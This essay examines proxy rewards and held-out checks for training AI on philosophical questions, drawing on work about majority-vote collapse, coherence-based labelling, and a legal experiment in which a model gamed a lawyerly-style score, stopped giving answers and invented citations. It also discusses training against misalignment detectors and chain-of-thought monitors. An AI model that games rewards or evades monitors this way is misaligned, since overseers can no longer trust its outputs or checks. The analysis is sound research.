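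Models trained with TTRL beat their untrained versions in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, did worse in four, and collapsed before the end of training in three. The worst completed run lowered a small model's score on a set of mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%. The failures occurred in the three weaker general-purpose models, while a larger version of one of them improved on all six benchmarks.

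*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the collapse reinforces itself. Rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model produce it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the problems that a small Llama model ended up getting wrong. The right answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems early in training and almost none by the final third. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected problems that ended badly. But the model had often been right at first, and problems that went wrong rarely recovered.

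Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, found that a common training algorithm makes weak majorities especially harmful. The algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so each response that matches the label gets a push proportional to

√((1 − f) / f)

where f is the share of responses that match. If 90% match, the push is 1/3. If only 10% match, it is 3, or nine times as large. The least certain labels thus produce the strongest push for each response.

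Yan and colleagues therefore reward the leading answer only if at least 37.5% of the responses give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and uncertain. On the Minerva benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 41.6% with this method, whereas plain majority training had peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated badly. The effect was smaller in other tests, and slightly negative for a 3-billion-parameter model on Minerva.

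A threshold of this kind filters out hesitant majorities but not confident mistakes, which Ding's audit suggests are common on hard questions. After majority-vote training, a model can also still give correct answers that lose the vote, as *TRUER* (2026) found in mathematics. *TRUER* addresses this by checking whether a popular answer is correct before rewarding it. Mathematicians have ways to do that, but philosophers would have to argue about whether the answer is correct.

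### Labels that predict one another

Majority voting requires many responses to the same question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked instead for agreement across questions. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiment on evaluators' approval.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, takes a collection of unlabelled claims and searches for the set of true/false labels that fit together best. The score of a set of labels D is

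U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. The search starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor starting points.

An example in the paper uses two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The contradiction rule requires opposite claims to have different labels. Several sets of labels satisfy it, including one in which lying and cheating are more harmless. The set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless scores highest, because the model can easily predict those two labels from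 each other.

The researchers then trained or prompted models with the labels they had found, and compared the results with those from an answer key or human labels:

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
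| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

People scored only 60% on the last task, so their labels would have been a poor guide. The result for common misconceptions is the most encouraging for philosophy, because popularity alone is a bad guide on that test and the method still found nearly all the right answers. However, models' training text also contains corrections of common misconceptions, while it contains no agreed correction of anyone's view of personal identity.

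Wen and colleagues report two ways the method fails. Mutual prediction alone can reward a useless solution, such as giving every claim the same label. When the task was to compare replies, this happened almost every time until they added the contradiction rule. The method also cannot find a concept that is not already prominent in the model. They tested this on pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun was always labeled better, and the method did no better than guessing.

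A developer working on philosophy would also have the problem that several prominent concepts could fit the same labels. A model that has read mostly authors who treat animals as property would probably find it easy to label "it is wrong to eat meat" false if "animals have a right to life" is labeled false. These labels would be consistent and support each other whether or not animals have rights.

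*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that explains both the success and the limit. It treats debate, mutual prediction and related methods as ways of choosing the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. These methods use no new labels but draw on everything the model learned from human text, so the paper calls the full process semi-supervised. On this account, coherence training brings out what the text already supports. If philosophical correctness is what people would endorse after careful reflection, the result is a rough summary of reflection so far, weighted towards people who wrote a lot. If it is a fact that most authors have missed, coherence training makes it harder to find.

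### Agreement on open-ended questions

An essay on free will has no final answer for a program to count, so researchers measure how similar in meaning different models' responses are. Tieman and Markou took their open-ended prompts from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study that, by their account, found that different models answer such prompts in substantially similar ways. Their own measurements are consistent with that finding. Across all 703 pairs of models, the average similarity between responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, on a scale with a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and IBM's Granite 4.1, for example, produced peanut puns with the same structure.

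Similarity of this kind narrows the range of views a reader meets. If ten models all answer the question of whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person by discussing the same two thought experiments and reaching the same cautious conclusion, a reader may mistake this for ten independent opinions. Comparing the answers won't reveal what every model left out, and a vote can't select an answer that no model proposed.

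But giving answers with similar meanings is, by itself, a poor sign that models share errors. In Tieman and Markou's data, models whose responses differed more in meaning were no less likely to fail together on other tests (the correlation was −0.019 after controlling for accuracy). A panel of models chosen because they defend different views of free will could still make the same mistakes elsewhere. Models may also answer alike because the answer is good, as ten competent logicians would when asked whether an argument is valid.

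### Who can identify the experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it takes an expert to recognize an expert. This happens when outsiders have no test of expertise that they can apply themselves and the field has no link to another field that has such a test. Ethics seems to come close to meeting both conditions. Nguyen thinks outsiders can sometimes find a good adviser in such a field, but they risk a runaway echo chamber, in which someone with poor judgement picks bad advisers and learns from them to trust that same judgement even more.

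Majority-vote training can produce a similar loop inside a single system, since the model learns its next opinions from answers selected by its current ones. A developer can also create such a loop through her choice of models. Suppose she finds utilitarianism obvious, chooses five models that reason well by her standards, and finds that they all favour it. Their agreement reflects her selection, and if she then trains a sixth model on their verdicts, it will agree with her too.

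She could reduce the risk by choosing the panel on some other basis, such as the models' record on questions with known answers. That would supply the link to a testable field that a cognitive island lacks, if skill on those questions carries over to choosing premises. Kim and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, because the models with the best records are also the most likely to be wrong together.

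## Keeping a check out of training: a legal-reasoning experiment and how a test loses value

A developer who picks a panel of models by their record on questions with known answers is using those answers as a test, not as a reward. The objector on LessWrong wanted to use plausibility the same way, only to detect errors. This works only if the check is still informative after training on other signals. Some legal questions have known answers, and *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a check in law that became useless even though it was never part of the reward.

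### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 16 sets of yes/no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. One set covers hearsay, for example, and another covers whether a court has jurisdiction over a person. They prompted the model to reason about the case and end with a line giving its answer.

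They then trained the model to raise a score with three ingredients:

score = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature is scored as the number of standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, up to a maximum of three. The formula does not measure whether the response is correct, or even whether it contains an answer. Sahoo and Shenk chose these features because lay readers tend to take a response full of case names and Latin as authoritative, so the formula is a crude proxy for the approval of people who know no law.

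Over 476 training steps, the smoothed score climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, the model changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
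| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Before training, the model answered 288 questions and got 160 right. Afterwards it answered about 35 and got 23 right. Its accuracy on answered questions rose, but 35 answers are too few to rule out guessing. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, or one answer in five.

The likely cause is the 256-token limit on responses. The score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which cut off the end, including the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or was cut off before it could answer. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle this.

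They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a score, but the proof assumes that adding an answer line leaves the three ingredients unchanged. Under that assumption, a long response earns the same score with or without an answer, so the proof doesn't show that leaving the answer out is better. The length limit probably favored leaving it out. Putting the answer first, as Sahoo and Shenk suggest, might have prevented much of the collapse.

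A similar score for philosophy might count references to Kant, technical terms and total words. A system trained on it could produce a long, scholarly essay on free will that never reaches a view on whether people have it, and many readers would take this for proper caution. But the experiment is weak evidence of how badly a philosophical system would do. It used one small model and one training run, the score was cruder than a reward model trained on human ratings, and the model started out no better than chance. What happened to the diagnostics is more relevant to philosophy.

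### The diagnostics that failed and the ones that worked

Sahoo and Shenk computed several diagnostics during the experiment that did not affect the reward. One of them, the Confidence Theater Score, rated how lawyerly a response looked from 0 to 1. It used the same three ingredients as the reward with different weights, but their scaling made it depend almost entirely on length. Before training, responses to the 84 questions scored from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, nearly all of them scored about 0.99, whether right or wrong, so the score could no longer distinguish one response from another.

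The rise in the average from 0.84 to 0.98 isn't a warning in itself, because a model that had learned to write long, excellent answers would have produced the same rise. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors. Leaving a check out of the reward doesn't protect it if training on the reward changes the features the check measures.

A second diagnostic checked the form of citations instead of their number. A case name passed if each party's name had at least three letters. The trained model's responses to the 84 questions contained 12 case names, and all 12 passed. Five were "Boxx v. Long", which Sahoo and Shenk interpret as a memorized pattern. Another, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. This check differed from the reward, but it was too easy to pass, and finding out which cases exist would require searching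 a case-law database.

The other two diagnostics did detect the problem. One was the running correlation between the score and correctness, which ended at about zero. The other measured how far gains in the score had exceeded gains in correctness. Both require an answer key.

The most useful warning sign was simpler and required no legal knowledge. The share of responses that gave an answer fell from 90% to 11%. This measure stayed informative because neither the score nor its components depended on it. But a developer has to think of such a measure in advance, and a model that ended every response with "Answer: Yes" would have passed this check.

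Researchers could measure how independent two checks are in fields where they know the answers. They would train a system on one check and then see whether the other still catches the errors that remain. If both checks fail at the same time, the developer effectively has only one.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks her next training run is equally likely to produce a system that tracks the truth on philosophical questions and one that merely satisfies the proxies she trains on. She has a check that 95% of truth-tracking systems pass and 30% of proxy-satisfying systems pass. By Bayes' rule, which Goldman's calculation also uses, a pass multiplies the odds that the system tracks the truth by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The odds start at 1 to 1, so her confidence rises from 50% to 76%.

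If the system fails, she can throw it away, train another from scratch and repeat until one passes. Repeating the test this way doesn't lower her confidence in the system that passes, which is still 76%. Each attempt has a 47.5% chance of producing a truth-tracking system that passes and a 15% chance of producing a proxy-satisfying system that passes, so 76% of passing systems are truth-tracking, no matter how many attempts came before. On average she needs 1.6 attempts.

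Now suppose she trains the system on the check. Truth-tracking systems still pass 95% of the time, but training teaches proxy-satisfying systems what the check looks for, and 90% of them pass. After a pass, her confidence that the system tracks truth is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. The check has become nearly worthless, even though the overall pass rate has risen from 62.5% to 92.5%.

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) makes this argument about tests for whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. In his example, 10% of training methods produce such a system, and the test gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If developers discard systems that fail until one passes, they can be 50% confident that it has the intended aims. He argues that if they train on the test instead, that confidence probably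 stays near 10%, because a system that would have failed needs only a small change to pass.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first to manage it probably speaks French. On the next corner, Bob puts up a poster announcing the same test, and passers-by look up the translation before they reach him.

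### When redrawing does not work

The 76% figure depends on the attempts being independent. In a comment on MacDermott's post, a reader points out that training methods may well succeed or fail together, because the problem may be easy or hard. In the extreme case, either all of the developer's methods produce truth-tracking systems or none does. If the first system passes, she should still be 76% confident that it tracks the truth. But if the first fails and the second passes, she should be only 18% confident, because the failure was strong evidence that none of her methods works. After two failures and a pass, the figure is below 2%.

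*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, raises the same worry about dependence and adds a second objection. Training on a check may also increase the share of good systems, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds given by that share by the strength of the check. In the example, training on the check cuts its strength from about 3.2 to about 1.06. She would break even if training also raised the share of truth-tracking systems from 50% to 75%. Above 75%, training on the check would be the better choice, even though she would learn almost nothing new from a pass.

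Whether that is realistic depends on the check. Training on settled philosophical puzzles might teach a system some real reasoning, and an improvement from 50% to 75% is possible. It is harder to see how training on a panel's sense that an essay sounds wise would make the system reach true conclusions more often. MacDermott's claim that training on a check is "doomed" therefore seems too strong as a general rule, though it fits the checks that are easiest to fake.

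With these numbers, false passes weaken the test more than false failures do. Raising the pass rate of truth-tracking systems from 95% to 100% would increase her confidence in a pass only from 76% to 77%. Halving the pass rate of proxy-satisfying systems, from 30% to 15%, would increase it to 86%. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, which studies language models that judge whether AI agents have completed their tasks. They argue that a false pass releases a broken agent, while a false failure only leads to a retry. Their method of writing instructions for the judge lowered the false-pass rate from 17.3% to 11.5% on one benchmark, without significantly improving overall agreement with the true outcomes. Because the drop amounts to three cases, their argument is more persuasive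 than this result.

In philosophy, false failures can also make a check less useful. A system that tracks the truth may give answers that strike people as implausible, as arguments for abolition once did. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a system tracks the truth. If 60% of truth-tracking systems pass a plausibility check and 30% of the others do, a pass raises our confidence to 67%. If only 30% of truth-tracking systems pass, a pass gives no evidence, even before anyone trains on the check.

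### Slower ways to use up a check

Developers rarely choose between training on a check and never looking at it. MacDermott acknowledges that they do not draw systems at random until one passes. They use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and usually aim for the highest score they can get. Each decision favours methods whose systems pass, including methods whose systems pass for the wrong reason. The pass rate of proxy-satisfying systems can then rise gradually:

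| Proxy-satisfying systems that pass | All systems that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.5% | 76% |
| 45% | 70% | 68% |
| 60% | 77.5% | 61% |
| 75% | 85% | 56% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 51% |

The developer can observe only the middle column, which looks like progress.

This happens much more slowly than in training, because the developer learns far less from the check. Ten pass/fail results can pick out at most one system in 1,024, whereas training in the legal experiment drew on about 15,000 scored responses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that researchers limit the number of reinforcement learning steps because the process eventually finds the weak points of any reward model. A check that developers consult but don't train on would presumably last longer, but it too would eventually lose its value.

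#### Overfitting to the questions

One way a check loses value is through luck. Suppose a check has 100 yes/no questions and a developer tries 100 versions of a system, all of which guess. The best will get about 62 or 63 right, by the same arithmetic as in the best-of-100 example. If she reports that version's score, she will be claiming a skill the system doesn't have. With 1,000 questions, the best version would score about 54%, so luck distorts the result less on a larger check. This is a problem for philosophy, since a held-out tenth of Cooper and colleagues' critiques would contain only 95 items.

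In *Science* in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data but can query a program that does. The program compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The method guarantees reliable answers to a very large number of questions, as long as few of them turn up a discrepancy.

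For years, image-recognition researchers compared their systems on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. If the leaders had merely adapted to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, and that reusing the old test had done little harm. This supports MacDermott's remark that overfitting to held-out data is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

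This reassurance covers only part of the problem in philosophy. Fresh questions can reveal that a system has adapted to particular test items, but not that it exploits a flaw in the check. If a panel tends to prefer long, confident essays and a developer keeps the methods the panel likes, the resulting system will also do well on new questions judged by a new panel with the same taste. No panel's verdict on personal identity is as close to the truth as the photograph labels were, since people can see whether a picture shows a dog.

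#### Release decisions

A check also loses value through decisions about what to release. The testers who felt the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off were a useful check partly because nobody had trained the model to please them. How useful they remain depends on how OpenAI acts on their concerns. Discarding a version the testers dislike resembles MacDermott's redrawing, but if staff adjust the same version until the testers stop complaining, they are optimizing it by hand for the testers' impressions.

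The LessWrong objector's plan has the same weakness, since developers who look for the fault behind an implausible answer may end up just making changes until the answer disappears. They could protect the check if, before rerunning the test, they wrote down the fault they suspect and predicted what else it should affect. A fix aimed at flattery, for instance, should also change the system's answers to questions that nobody on the panel has seen.

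#### Questions that leak into the training text

Developers can also spoil a check without acting on its results, if its questions appear in their models' training text. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a fix, which is then checked with tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier set. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

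OpenAI wanted to know why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Most of the faults were tests that required something the problem description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. A good programmer who had never seen the solutions might therefore score no more than about 84%.

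Some models had seen solutions to the test problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of when that parameter was added to the software. All the models OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Near the maximum score, part of any further gain would therefore reflect exposure to the answers, and a model that programs better but lacks that exposure could score lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

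The audit required several rounds of expert review, even though each problem had a working solution for comparison. Errors in a philosophical test would be harder to find, and leaks would do at least as much damage. If Cooper and colleagues' critiques and ratings entered a model's training text, the model could recall that the objection to Aunt Dahlia's infallibility deserves a rating of about 0.95 without following the argument. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. A philosopher could write new arguments in private to keep their exact wording from leaking, but the arguments would probably still resemble published ones.

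### What holding out costs

A developer who holds out a check gives up whatever the system could have learned from it. How much that matters depends on whether she holds out part of a signal or all of it. Suppose she has 10,000 careful comparisons of philosophical answers and reserves half. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, losing those 5,000 reduces the best achievable gain by only about 4%. If she has only 3,000, the decision is harder, because reserving half would leave her with fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. She could end up with a useless training signal and a small test.

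Holding out a whole kind of signal is a greater loss, because the system can't learn from any of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against proxies for the wanted behaviour can help to produce that behaviour. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A system never trained on expert judgements of arguments might have nothing to learn from about how experts weigh a premise. The developer would then have an excellent test but no system likely to pass it.

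The number of runs she can afford also matters. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes a case in which runs cost $10 billion each and a company would discard only a few before giving up on the approach. In the example above, a developer who can pay for only one run has a 37.5% chance of ending up with a system that fails the check, and such a system has only about a 7% chance of tracking the truth. She will be under pressure to release it anyway. If she would give in, the only benefit of holding out the check is an accurate idea of how bad the system is.

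The same reply suggests deciding what to train on by asking whether a proxy is a requirement for the goal or only a rough approximation of it. Giving an answer is a requirement for answering a legal question well, so Sahoo and Shenk's proposal to penalize missing answers makes sense. The penalty would make the best warning sign in their experiment less useful, but the sign would no longer be needed, since the fault it detected would be rare. Consistency is also a requirement in philosophy, because a theory that contradicts itself can't be entirely right. A careful tone is only a sign of good thinking, so it would be better kept out of training and used as a check.

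Timing may also help. According to the reply, some proxies are hard for a weak system to fake but easy for a strong one, much as customs that reveal a child's character may reveal little about an adult's. A developer could train on a panel's verdicts while the AI is too weak to model the panel, then stop and keep other checks for the end. This works only if early lessons persist through later training, which the reply presents as possible but not established.

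Companies already deliberately avoid grading models on one source of information, their written reasoning. Researchers have found that training a model against a monitor of this reasoning can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to produce reasoning that the monitor accepts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advised developers in September 2026 not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach models to evade monitoring.

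### Which of the four proxies a developer can hold out

Checkable questions are the easiest to keep out of training, because a developer can set aside individual questions or a whole subject. She might train a system on mathematics and law and save voting theory for the final test. Doing well there would show some transfer between fields, which random questions from the training subjects cannot show. But philosophy's settled puzzles are famous, and their solutions appear throughout the training text. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because they concern future events, so nobody can have published the answers. Philosophers settle new questions too rarely to supply many whose answers are still unpublished.

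Legibility is harder to keep out of training. If developers don't train for it at all, readers might have nothing they can check, as with the prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only on correctness. Developers can instead keep particular readers' judgments out of training. The contractors in the prover-verifier experiment were a held-out check, because training used the small model's verdicts and not theirs. But they tended to miss the same errors as the small model, so the two checks were not independent in the way that Sahoo and Shenk recommend. Readers from another philosophical tradition might make better held-out judges than more readers from the same one.

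A developer can easily keep agreement between models out of the reward by never using majority votes as labels, but this does not make the models' errors independent. To make agreement a proper held-out test, she would need a second model trained on different text by a different method, and she would have to keep it out of every decision about the first. Few organisations could afford to do this just for a test, and the second model might be too weak to be worth consulting.

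Endorsement is the hardest check to keep out of training. Before any developer adds a reward, a language model learns from a large amount of human writing, including arguments that persuaded people, comments on why they did, and reviews by people who were not convinced. By learning to predict this text, it learns a good deal about what people find convincing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the general point that an ordinary training objective already contains many such proxies. Removing all of that writing from the training data would also remove most of what the model knows about philosophy.

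The objector's proposal can still help, because knowing what convinces people is different from being under pressure to convince them. Ordinary training text already helps proxy-satisfying systems pass a plausibility check, so in the probability model their pass rate may be 50% where the developer hoped for 30%. A pass would then give 66% confidence instead of 76%. Rewarding plausibility would raise their pass rate further.

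Developers could estimate the head start in fields with answer keys. They would have a model with no training on approval argue for wrong answers to legal or mathematical questions, and count how often a panel accepts them. If the panel accepts 50%, a plausibility check in philosophy probably has at least that rate of false passes, since nobody there can look up the answer afterwards. Developers would need to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more capable models usually argue better for wrong answers as well as right ones.
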